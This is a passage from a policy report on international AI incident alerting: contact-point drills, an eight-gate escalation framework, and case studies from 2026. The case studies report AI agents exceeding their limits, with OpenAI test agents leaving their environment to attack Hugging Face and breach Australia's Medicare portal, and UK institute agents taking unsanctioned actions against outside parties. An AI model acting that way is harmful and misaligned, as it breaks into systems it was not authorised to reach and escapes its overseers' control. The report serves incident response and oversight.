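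If only seven of the ten governments name an office, those seven should start without the others. Waiting for all ten would keep the seven from warning one another until the slowest member was ready, and a functioning group of seven might persuade the rest to join.

In the second month, the offices would verify one another's identities by exchanging credentials and practising calling back on a number already in the directory, instead of one supplied in the message. The coordinator would then send every office a forged alert asking it to shut something down. To pass, an office would have to call back before acting. Even if only one office out of ten failed, all of them should repeat the training, because a criminal needs to fool only one.

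Unannounced test calls would follow for three months. Each office would receive four, including at least one in the middle of a weekend night, local time. The caller would ask the duty officer to acknowledge the message and get the institute's expert on the line. A reasonable pass mark would be an acknowledgement within an hour on at least 36 of the 40 calls and the expert on the line within two hours on at least 32, with no office missing the one-hour limit more than once. This is a higher standard than the police network achieved, but the Network has only ten members and would have chosen its duty officers for this purpose.

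Four calls are too few to judge an office with confidence. An office that acknowledged only 70% of calls in time would still have about a 65% chance of passing by missing no more than one of the four. With 12 calls and the same limit of one miss, its chance of passing would fall to about 9%. The coordinator should therefore keep calling once a month after the pilot ends, and should not declare any office reliable until a year has passed.

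In the sixth month, the members would hold one exercise, preferably on a Saturday. It should start with a developer's report and involve an emergency that a cyber centre might overlook. For example, a developer finds that its agent has been making unauthorised payments through a Kenyan medical supplier's account, and cannot locate every copy of the agent. Hospitals may run out of drugs within two days. The developer calls its own country's contact point, which alerts Kenya and the other members. The organisers would secretly tell one on-call expert not to answer, to test the backup.

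To pass, the developer's country should send the alert within an hour of the developer's call, and Kenya should acknowledge it within another hour. An expert and someone with the power to stop the payments should be on the line within three hours of the call. The organisers should also record each time an officer waited for permission, since those delays will probably matter more than slow typing or a wrong number.

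The coordinator would publish the results within 30 days of the exercise. Naming the offices that did not answer would put pressure on their governments, but it would also show attackers which countries do not answer on a Saturday night. A fair compromise is to publish the number of offices that replied within 15 minutes, one hour and 12 hours, and the number that passed each stage, but give the names only to members. Any member that wanted credit for a good result could publish its own.

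## Deciding when to send an alert, tried on incidents of 2026

In a real incident, the duty officer has to decide whether there is an emergency, often based on one phone call, whereas in an exercise the organisers make that decision. If every officer relied on their own judgement, one country might report every stray agent while another reported nothing. The members therefore need a shared alert threshold, an agreed test of which incidents a contact point must or may report to other governments.

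### Why the threshold is hard to set

A low threshold for sending alerts hides real emergencies among false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contact points receive 1,000 reports in a year and ten of them concern real emergencies. A lenient test might catch nine of the ten but also let through a tenth of the harmless reports. The officers would then send 108 alerts, and only one in twelve would be real. A strict test might let through only 1% of the harmless reports but catch only six of the emergencies. The officers would then send about 16 alerts, which any duty desk could handle, but the other four emergencies would spread without warning.

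Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that false alarms erode a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed alarms let harm build up undetected.

In principle, the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing an emergency did 50 times as much harm as sending a false alert, an officer should use a low threshold and send an alert whenever the chance of an emergency exceeded about 2%. But the harm from each false alert grows as they accumulate, because an official who has been woken by ten of them will be slower to act on the eleventh call.

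Governments may also disagree about where the threshold lies or whether an incident has crossed it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that such disagreement can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avert a catastrophe. Players who did not know how much would be enough stopped contributing, even though they preferred to cooperate. A rough test that all ten members apply in the same way may therefore be more useful than separate national tests, even if those are more careful.

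### The eight gates

Gomez, Ball and colleagues propose a shared test of this kind in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). Most of them belong to a research programme run from Arcadia Impact, and one works at The Future Society. They reviewed California's SB 53, the EU AI Act and emergency rules in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, and chose eight criteria from 27 candidates. They left out the attacker's intent, for example, because responders rarely know it at the start and need help from abroad either way.

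An assessor applies the criteria to an incident in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries should mobilise together, "Alert" means that they should receive information or support, and "Discard" means that no international response is needed. A contact point would send a message after either of the first two, mainly to ask other governments to act after "Escalate" and mainly to inform them after "Alert".

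At Gate 1, the assessor judges whether AI was a cause of the incident and records high, medium or low confidence in the answer. If the evidence is weak, the incident stays in the process while someone looks for more. The assessor discards an incident only when reasonably sure that AI played no part.

Gate 2 is whether the incident falls in an excluded field, such as military use. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions, because they want to cover every potentially severe incident.

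Gate 3 is the most useful one for a duty officer, because any of three events leads straight to Escalate even if nobody has yet come to harm:

- An AI system has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that anyone would need to run it), and nobody has confirmed that they are contained.
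- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system or a group of agents.

In each case there is little time to act, severe and perhaps permanent harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects. The WHO rules contain a similar list, under which a government must report even one case of smallpox without first assessing how serious it is.

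At Gate 4, the assessor checks whether the incident belongs to a pattern. Two incidents belong together if they share a technical cause, such as the same model, and happened within about 30 days of each other. The window is about 60 days for a shared context, such as the same way of using agents, and about 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. The assessor then adds up the harm from the whole group. EU financial rules combine incidents in a similar way over six months. A developer can usually find only the technical matches on its own, because finding the others requires reports from several companies.

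At Gate 5, the assessor checks whether harm has occurred in any of ten categories, from physical injury to privacy, and then rates it from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A rating of 4 or 5 in any category leads to Escalate. This threshold is meant to lie between the EU's loosely defined "serious" harm and SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

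Incidents with milder harm go on to gate 6, which concerns spread. Confirmed harm in two or more countries leads to Escalate. If the harm is still spreading across borders, the outcome is Escalate when it is irreversible or stopping it requires action in another country, and Alert otherwise. The assessor also asks whether the affected country can cope alone. The answer would matter a great deal to Kenya, but the written rule does not tie it to an outcome.

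Gate 7 is for incidents that have stopped spreading but caused permanent damage with consequences abroad. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four levels of recovery: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring the institutions or public trust it damaged. They express the unrecoverable share at each level as a number, D, from 0 (everything can be recovered) to 1 (nothing can). If control can never be regained, D is 1 at that level and at both later levels.

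Nobody knows D on the first night, so the assessor uses the worst value that fits the early reports. This follows an argument from environmental economics that when damage might be permanent, it is worth keeping options open until better information arrives.

Gate 8 deals with near misses. The outcome is Alert if the averted harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. Otherwise, it is Discard.

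### The trial on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten documented incidents and varied the details of each to see when the outcome changed. Five escalated:

- A group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries.
- Thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour.
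- About 500,000 people a week showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking in their ChatGPT conversations.
- Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign across several countries.
- A related Russian network planted false stories online so that AI models would learn them in training.

Two incidents ended in Alert. In one, a database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, was exposed. The researchers who found it helped contain the exposure within hours. In the other, an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

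Three of the ten incidents ended in Discard. In an alleged ricin plot in India, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In a school shooting in Canada, OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations but allegedly did not tell the authorities, and AI was not a cause of the attack. Gomez and colleagues discarded the third, the Israeli military's use of AI to choose targets, because it was military. This seems to conflict with their gate 2, which excludes nothing. They estimated that the case would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten, and they ask whether there needs to be a way to refer such cases to another body.

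The trial and the legal review pointed to three weaknesses in existing reporting rules. The most important for contact points is that many rules require a report only after harm is confirmed. A developer can see that someone has stolen its model but not what the thief does with it, and under SB 53 such a theft generally becomes reportable only once it has hurt someone, when it may be too late to act. The rules also tend to treat each incident separately, and they use legal terms that are too hard to apply quickly in an emergency. For example, an engineer cannot easily tell whether an agent has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

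Gomez and colleagues call the framework's severity gate "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm, because the upper ratings describe tangible losses. The Grok images scored only 3 in several categories, and the scale did not account for the fact that some victims were children. Gomez and colleagues give two different explanations for why this case escalated. In one passage, the severity gate caught it once they had added up the harm. In another, it escalated only because it had spread across borders.

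A continuous harm, such as a chatbot that affects vulnerable users everywhere, will pass gate 6 every day, so an alert would always be justified and would soon be uninformative. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest agreeing on a baseline rate and escalating when incidents rise above it. It would be simpler for an emergency line to leave continuous harms to regulators unless they suddenly increase.

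The trial shows that people can classify a varied set of incidents this way, but not that they can do it quickly or that two countries would agree, because the test's designers also applied it. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently, and they recommend group exercises. The Network could run one by giving the same ten descriptions to ten duty officers, with 15 minutes for each.

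The three cases below happened after the April paper, so the classifications are this report's own. Some are debatable, and all rest on public accounts.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what followed, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

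Nobody noticed at first when an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare web portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI began reviewing its models' behaviour after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and that its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. The company's email reached Services Australia, which runs the portal, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that the agency checked its public inbox once a day and was used to finding hoaxes there.

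Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, at 5.26 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. Nobody had yet told Australia's AI institute. On 19 September a minister's aide asked whether anyone had involved it and suggested doing so soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted Services Australia shortly afterwards. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

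Most of the delay occurred inside OpenAI. The company took about 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. (The total is usually given as 84 days because it is counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.) A contact point could not have shortened the first period, because nobody knew there was anything to report.

It might have shortened the second delay. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes OpenAI telling ITPro that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". A number to call and an agreed rule that suspicion is enough to send an alert would have made it easier for OpenAI to share partial findings in August.

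An alert would most clearly have saved time in Australia, where more than five days passed between the email and the call to the Signals Directorate. A round-the-clock cybersecurity centre helped check the report on the night of 14 September. Its analysts could presumably have started on the 10th if OpenAI had contacted them directly.

Taken alone, the incident ends in Discard. AI was clearly the cause, but none of the three events in gate 3 had occurred. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept its access, so the known harm was minor, reversible and confined to one country. It was not a severe near miss either, because the portal held no personal records.

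Gate 4 can change this result. The Hugging Face attack came 23 days after the breach and also involved OpenAI agents that went beyond their task during a test. If the assessor treats the two as a pattern, there is confirmed harm both inside and outside Australia, and gate 6 leads to Escalate. Gate 6 sets no minimum severity, so trivial harm in two countries would be enough. This is a flaw, because governments would soon ignore a network that mobilised ten of them over a statistics portal.

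The assessor should count the days between the events themselves. Counted back from 10 September, the Hugging Face attack ended 59 days earlier, which is too long ago for a shared technical cause and one day inside the limit for a shared context. A developer that investigates slowly could push its own incidents out of the window if the days were counted this way.

The sensible outcome is an alert, because other governments had good reason to check their own websites but did not need to do anything urgent for Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by the time OpenAI answered questions at the parliamentary inquiry, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended.

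### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hundreds of them had left a test environment, according to Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible, or move to contain them, until 20 July. Those dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage of it. It is unclear when OpenAI first informed a government, though at some point it sent the EU's AI Office a report that the office judged insufficient.

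Hugging Face, the victim, therefore raised the alarm four days before OpenAI, the developer, understood its own part in the attack. Hugging Face could tell that someone was inside its systems, and OpenAI had the records that would show who, but neither company had all the information. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar split between developers, who see the hazard, and others, who see the harm.

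A contact point would have been most useful here. If Hugging Face had called one as soon as it noticed the intrusion, the duty officer could have asked every large developer whether any of its agents were responsible. OpenAI might still have needed a day or two to search its records, but it would have had a reason to start up to a week earlier.

On 20 July the case met the third condition in gate 3 because OpenAI had not yet confirmed that it could stop all the agents. The outcome is Escalate. A second message could have lowered the level once the agents were contained.

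Before that date, gate 3 is hard to apply because it depends on whether the developer has control, and nobody outside OpenAI knew which developer to ask. If an attack is still under way and appears to involve AI agents, the duty officer should treat an unknown developer as one that has lost control. This will produce some false alarms when the attacker turns out to be a criminal who controls the model, but the victim will need help then too.

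### The UK institute's own tests

The UK institute's agents acted against real people and organisations from 25 to 28 July, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. The institute declared an incident, stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, none of which succeeded, and knows of no real-world harm. Cyber Daily dates the institute's public account to 4 August.

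This was much faster than OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach. The longest delay before containment was the period of up to three days when the agents were active and unnoticed, and an emergency telephone line would not have shortened it. The line could have helped in the following week, because other institutes run similar tests and an alert on 28 July would have warned them seven days before the public account did.

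Containment had restored control, so gate 3 no longer applied, and no known harm remained to assess at gates 5 to 7. The classification therefore depends on gate 8, where the assessor has to imagine what would have happened if the attempts had succeeded. Severe harm is possible but far from certain, so a cautious assessor could answer no and discard the case. That would be a mistake, because the failure could easily recur at another institute. Alert is the better classification, and for near misses during tests, the members should drop the requirement that the averted harm would have been severe.

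If this case were treated as part of a pattern with Hugging Face, a strict reading would lead to Escalate, as with the Medicare breach. But by the evening of 28 July, other governments had nothing left to contain.

The case also raises the question of who should decide whether to send an alert, because the institute that would normally advise the duty officer had caused the incident. It had reasons to stay quiet, including embarrassment and the risk of upsetting Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it was testing with some safeguards switched off. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute later listed its own test design choices among the possible causes. It published all this within a week, so there is no sign that it tried to hide anything, but another institute in the same position might hesitate.

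An institute's testers should therefore have no control over alerts about their own tests. Whoever monitors the institute's network should call the national duty officer as soon as an agent acts against an outside party, without first judging how serious the incident is. The officer, who works for the cyber centre, not the institute, decides whether to send an alert. Any technical advice the officer needs should come from someone outside the team that ran the test, or from another member's institute. The testers still have to explain what happened, since nobody else knows the set-up, but they should not be able to delay the alert.

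### What other governments learned, and when

The table puts the three timelines side by side.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | UK institute's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 11–13 July | 25–28 July |
| Detection by the agents' operator | By 12 August | 20 July | 28 July |
| Notice to a government | 10 September | EU's AI Office, date unclear | The institute is itself part of the government |
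| Public disclosure | 23 September | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 4 August |
| Delay inside the operator | About 54 days to notice and 29 to report | A week after the attack ended | Up to three days to notice |
| Time a contact point could have saved | About five days in Australia, and up to 29 more if OpenAI had called with partial facts | Up to about a week | Up to seven days for other institutes, none for containment |
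| Classification (author's own) | Alert | Escalate | Alert |

There is no public sign that one institute warned another in any of these cases. Information Age's account of the nine days after OpenAI's email mentions an intelligence agency, several ministers and eventually Australia's institute, but no foreign institute. The institutes may have talked privately, particularly the British and Australian ones, which had agreed in May to share what they learned about advanced models.

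OpenAI knew about its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack five days before the British tests went wrong. An alert on 20 July could have included a request that every institute watch the outgoing traffic from its cyber tests, and the UK institute might then have caught its agents on the first day. But the attack had been public since 16 July, so the institute may well have known the outline already. An alert is useful only if it adds something to the news, such as a specific request.

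### A shorter test for the night

Eight gates, some with several questions of their own, are too many for a duty officer who has just taken an alarming call. Three questions would cover most of what cannot wait until morning:

1. Has one of the three events in gate 3 happened, or might it have?
2. Does stopping severe harm require someone in another country to act?
3. Could the same failure be happening elsewhere?

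If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the officer should request action in the alert and expect an acknowledgement within an hour. If only the third answer is yes, the officer should send an informational alert, which recipients can read without waking anybody. An expert would go through the full framework the next day and raise, lower or withdraw the alert.

This test gives the same results for the three cases: a request for action for Hugging Face and information for the other two. It would also limit the number of calls. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations could have become one information alert with a few updates, instead of 100 calls at night.

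### A sample first alert

The sample alert below is fictional. In this scenario, OpenAI telephones an Australian duty officer at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September instead of emailing. The caller gives the officer the contents of the real email and the date of the breach. The officer has spent less than an hour on the matter, and nobody in Australia has examined the portal.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | AUS-1, first message. 10 September 2026, 3.30 a.m. in Canberra (9 September, 17.30 UTC) |
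| Sender | Duty officer, Australian contact point. To check this message, call the number in the directory |
| Type | Information, with one request. No emergency confirmed |
| System involved | An agent in an internal OpenAI test. Model not yet identified |
| Known | OpenAI's security team reported the incident by telephone. We called back on its listed number and confirmed the caller's identity. The website it named belongs to the Australian government and is online |
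| Reported by OpenAI, not yet checked | In June the agent opened non-public files behind a government health statistics website and created a small test file. OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached personal records or kept its access |
| Suspected | OpenAI's agents may have entered government websites in other countries. We base this only on the June incident and the July attack on Hugging Face. Confidence: low |
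| Not known | Whether the agent entered other Australian websites, and whether anyone else has used the same weakness |
| Harm so far | None confirmed |
| Request | Ask the managers of your public data websites to keep their access records from 1 June onwards. You do not need to take anything offline |
| Who may see this | Duty officers, on-call experts and website managers. Please do not publish |
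| Acknowledge by | The end of your next working day |
| Next update | Noon on 10 September in Canberra, or earlier if the facts change. We will correct or withdraw this message if it proves wrong |

The "known" entry is short because a developer's account of its own incident is only a claim, even when the caller is genuine. Naming the website would have shown every reader where to find an unrepaired weakness, so the alert leaves it out. The request concerns old records because many organisations delete them after a few months, so by September the records from June might soon be gone.

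In later messages, the officer would move facts from one line to another. On 15 September, when Services Australia confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline, the officer could have marked the weakness as known and named the site. The officer would have needed longer to resolve the line about other Australian websites. In September, ministers described the agents' visits to three of those sites as normal, but by the time of the inquiry OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had obtained data from at least five government sites, including some that was not public.

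## Mandate and confidentiality without a treaty

No agreement obliges Australia to send an alert like that one, or the other nine members to answer it and keep its details secret. Each duty officer would have only the permission their own government had given them. A treaty could settle this for all ten members at once, but governments usually take years to conclude one, and in October 2026 the United States would not join even a G7 statement on sharing information about AI incidents. So it matters how much the members can do without one.

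### What the members have promised so far

A treaty could require a government that learned of an AI emergency to tell the others, even if the news embarrassed it or hurt one of its companies. It could require recipients to acknowledge the alert and use their legal powers to help. It could also make recipients protect shared secrets and give the sender's officials legal authority to disclose them. Members' shares of the costs could be fixed in the treaty too. A new minister could not end the arrangement just by ceasing to take part, because the government would have to withdraw formally, usually after a period of notice. The WHO and Budapest networks show that such duties don't guarantee prompt reports or a secure budget, but they at least give other governments grounds for complaint.

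The mission statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes issued in 2024 provides none of the five. In it, the institutes' leaders say only what they "plan" to do in four areas, and they qualify each plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". A member can therefore share nothing and claim that sharing was never appropriate. The institutes also act "in line with our mandates", so the statement gives their directors no powers beyond those their own governments allow. The Seoul statement carries more political weight because heads of government adopted it, but its phrase about monitoring incidents is also optional.

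Shortly before the launch, Adan and colleagues at IAPS described the Network as "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity". It had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. A gathering cannot employ a duty officer, hold a budget or sign a contract for a secure messaging service, so one member has to do these things for the others. Adan and colleagues proposed more structure, including joint funding, votes for core members and a secretariat with permanent seats, probably for Britain and the United States. The members do not seem to have adopted these proposals. One advantage of the loose arrangement is that those who want contact points do not have to amend a charter or win a vote.

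### From a working procedure to a treaty

The members could commit themselves in four ways, from the lightest to the heaviest. The times in the table are estimates.

| Instrument | Who can sign | Likely time | What it secures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working procedure | Heads of the institutes and of the offices that answer the telephone | 2 to 6 months | Numbers, message format, reply times and drills | A new director drops it, or a duty officer lacks permission to follow it |
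| Memorandum | Institutes or ministries, if their governments let them | 6 to 12 months | Written permission to send alerts, a promise of confidentiality, a division of costs | Lawyers narrow it until it covers little, and nobody can enforce the rest |
| Ministerial declaration | Ministers or heads of government | A few months, or never if one government refuses | Political backing and a reason for agencies to take part | Ministers agree on vague wording and move on |
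| Binding agreement | Governments, often with their parliaments' approval | 3 to 7 years, or months after a disaster | Duties to notify and answer, protection for secrets, contributions | Some governments never ratify it, and its definitions become outdated |

A working procedure is the quickest option because no parliament has to approve it. The members took about seven months to produce their first guidance document, and two pages of contact numbers and reply times should take less. If a duty officer sits in a national cyber centre, as most should, the head of that centre has to sign the procedure along with the head of the institute, because the institute should not make promises for people who never agreed to them.

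Officials can sometimes get ministers' backing for practical work of this kind. G7 finance officials had been discussing exercises that simulate AI-driven cyberattacks, and their ministers approved the plan in October 2026, according to Reuters' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks*. The officials will use the exercises to test their existing protocols and revise their manuals. The United States, a G7 member, evidently did not stop the plan, so it may object less to exercises than to joint statements, though one case is weak evidence for this.

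A memorandum usually creates no enforceable duties, but it can have effects under a member's domestic law. The Australian government has released its messages about the Medicare breach, and a foreign government might worry that its own alerts would be released too. Freedom-of-information laws in Britain and Australia have exemptions for information that another government supplied in confidence. If all the members stated in a memorandum that they send alerts in confidence, officials could rely on those exemptions more easily.

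Ministers have more influence than institutes, but they have to agree on a text. In May 2026, the G7's digital ministers got only as far as "further discussions" on how to assess AI risks, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. At two meetings in September and October, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, asked the G7 to go further and set up a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents.

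She told French senators that the United States had declined to join the other six countries in a joint statement and had asked to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which retells a Politico report. A White House official called the proposal vague and said the administration worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. France published a summary in its own name and plans to resume the talks in December. Jiji Press had reported that the G7 "agreed to strengthen cooperation", which overstates the result.

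President Macron got signatures on his own text, the Paris Call of 9 November. After meeting about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, he announced that everyone had committed to "better sharing of alerts in the event of a serious incident", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the seven companies taking part. Developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut down their models, but the French announcement set no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out.

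*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained it is too weak. The complaint is fair, because Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with a "shared interest and common responsibility", a promise too general for any company to break. The Network's coordinator could still use the Paris Call to set up contact points by writing to each of the seven companies, quoting Macron's announcement and asking who would make the first phone call at night and which number they would use.

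A binding agreement takes far longer. Governments began drafting the Budapest Convention in 1997, and it came into force in 2004. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent to a treaty, although presidents can make some binding agreements without that consent.

### Whether alerting needs a treaty

A supporter of a treaty could argue that a voluntary network is less reliable in the cases where its members need it most. A government will readily pass on a warning about a criminal gang but may hesitate when the warning concerns an AI agent belonging to one of its own companies. A voluntary network also depends on who is in office, and the American position on British access to new models reportedly reversed within three weeks in the autumn of 2026. Neither a working procedure nor a memorandum can override secrecy laws, and a US federal official who discloses a company's trade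 secrets without legal authority commits a crime.

These reasons support seeking a treaty eventually, but they are weak grounds for waiting until one exists. A treaty binds governments, and most of the delay in the Medicare case occurred inside OpenAI. To shorten that delay, parliaments would have to pass laws that make companies report sooner, which they can do without a treaty. Parliaments can also give their countries' duty officers legal authority to share certain facts abroad.

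Waiting for a treaty could also take a very long time. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and others called for international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) describes one path they suggested, in which countries would draft the limits, scientists would publish verifiable standards, and international forums would endorse them before governments negotiated a treaty. In *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, Transformer judged that the call was unlikely to change much, largely because of American opposition. France's experience in the G7 a year later suggests that this obstacle remains.

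A voluntary arrangement can become binding later, as the G7's police network did. Nuclear safety is an even better precedent because it concerns alerts. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty on the early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it came into force a month later. They moved that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before.

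Chatham House recommends that governments prepare AI agreements in a similar way and keep the drafts ready for a crisis. It cites a 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Governments could conclude that agreement fairly quickly because an American-led draft had existed for years. For AI, governments would settle the scope, main obligations and wording in advance, and divide the draft into separable parts so that they could use the ones that fit the crisis. They would leave disputes over enforcement and sovereignty until later. A draft on AI alerts could be very short because the working procedure would already contain the details.

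A voluntary arrangement could stay voluntary and give ministers an excuse to do no more. In the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in the G7, developers publish reports on how they follow an international code of conduct. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the number of participating organisations rose from 19 in April 2025 to 31 in October 2026, but that reporting is voluntary. A company with something to hide can therefore choose not to report.

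The members could guard against this by setting a review date in the procedure. After a year, they would count the alerts that arrived late or not at all and find out why. If duty officers had missed calls, the remedy would be more staff. If lawyers or ministers had repeatedly held alerts back, the members would have evidence for a treaty and would know which article to write first. They should therefore start with the procedure, add a memorandum on confidentiality within the first year, and keep a draft treaty ready.

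### What the institutes can safely share

A duty officer with permission to send an alert still has to know what it may contain. The closest published guide is *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), by Lara Thurnherr of King's College London. It proposes a provisional way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the Network.

She first considers whether sharing would build agreement, trust or capacity among the institutes. If it would, she looks at two risks. The information may be sensitive or belong to a company, and a leak may help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security. Where the risks are low, she would have the institutes share by default. These "no brainers" include definitions of AI incidents, standards for evaluations, and testing software. Where the risks are uncertain, in the "gray area", she would have them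 decide case by case. This area includes detailed testing methods and results for models already on the market.

"High trust" information should stay out of the Network for now, although an institute might share it with a close ally. This category includes model weights, test results for unreleased models and reports of cyber incidents at major AI developers.

Like IAPS, Thurnherr worries that companies will cooperate less if their secrets spread. Her other main concern is leaks, which could help a rival state or a criminal and become more likely with every recipient. With a hypothetical 2% chance of each recipient leaking a message, the chance of a leak would be about 4% for two recipients and 17% for nine. She also mentions the staff time sharing takes and the danger that all the institutes come to rely on the same research, but these matter less for alerts.

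Her position is awkward for contact points because the items she would withhold include cyber incident reports, the closest to an alert. She wrote that the Network "in its current state" did not seem the best forum for them. She worried that detailed reports could show thieves how to break into a developer. But she accepted that institutes might share less detailed reports, and a first alert can leave out such detail.

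Her framework also leaves out the main benefit of an alert. A warning may prevent harm the same night, whereas agreement, trust and capacity grow over years, so an alert can justify a risk that routine research would not. The risk also depends on timing. Thurnherr moves test results from "high trust" to the "gray area" once a model is released, and a software flaw similarly becomes much safer to discuss once everyone has repaired it. She recommends splitting her categories more finely, which would help with alerts because a single alert can contain several kinds of information with different risks.

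### Rules for four kinds of sensitive material

Suppose an AI agent built by a Canadian company is inside hospital computer systems in Japan and France. It got in through an unpatched flaw in a scheduling program and has copied patients' records. The company has told Canada's duty officer how it trained the agent, and a Canadian intelligence agency has intercepted some of the agent's traffic. The rules proposed below, which are based on Thurnherr's categories, would let the officer send a useful warning that night without revealing the company's or the agency's secrets.

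| Material | In the first alert, to every contact point | Later, to members that need it | Not through the Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | What the agent does to other people's systems | Details that help stop the agent, with the company's consent | Model weights, code and training methods |
| Classified material | An unclassified summary | Classified details, over an existing secure channel between the two governments | How the intelligence agency obtained them |
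| Personal data | Only the internet addresses and account names that recipients have to block | Victims' names, to the country that has to warn them | Complete patient records |
| Usable vulnerability | The kind of system at risk and a protective step | Technical details, to the cyber centres that protect such systems | Instructions for repeating the attack |

The hospitals can already see that the agent is searching their networks for passwords, so the officer reveals no trade secret by mentioning it. The training method, however, may be a trade secret. The simplest solution is to ask the company during its first call what the officer may pass on tonight. Institutes could also add a clause to their testing agreements in which developers consent in advance to the release of certain details in an emergency. Developers will probably agree more readily to a short list of details than to a general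 power to disclose.

The intelligence agency decides who may see what it has intercepted. It should write an unclassified summary at the same time as the classified report, so that the duty officer doesn't have to find someone to approve one at 3 a.m. Canada could then send the details to France and Japan if it has a secure arrangement with each. The other members would get only the summary, which should be marked as incomplete in the alert because a recipient who thought it was complete might stop looking too soon.

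Some of the most useful details in an alert can be personal data. Under EU law, even an IP address can count. The same law allows transfers to other countries for important reasons of public interest, and stopping an attack on hospitals should qualify, but the members' lawyers should confirm that before the first alert. France needs to know which French patients to warn, but Kenya does not, so the officer should leave patients' names out of anything that goes to all ten members.

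The officer should call the maker of the scheduling program about the flaw at once, because the maker has to write the repair and needs the full details. At first, the other contact points need to know only a protective step, such as disconnecting hospital scheduling systems from the internet. Even that gives attackers a hint, but an agent is already using the flaw in two countries.

Cybersecurity teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how far a recipient may share a message. The contact points could adopt the labels unchanged, so their cyber centres would not need to learn a new system. But nobody can enforce a label across borders without a treaty. If a member ignored one, the others could only complain and send that member less information next time.

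### Proposals for a body with a firmer mandate

Some people would rather create a stronger body than extend a loose network. The signatories of the scientists' letter of 13 October, who come from 34 countries and include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want governments to work with AI and cybersecurity experts to set up an international body, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026). It would set standards for safely running models connected to the internet, and organisations would report containment failures to it.

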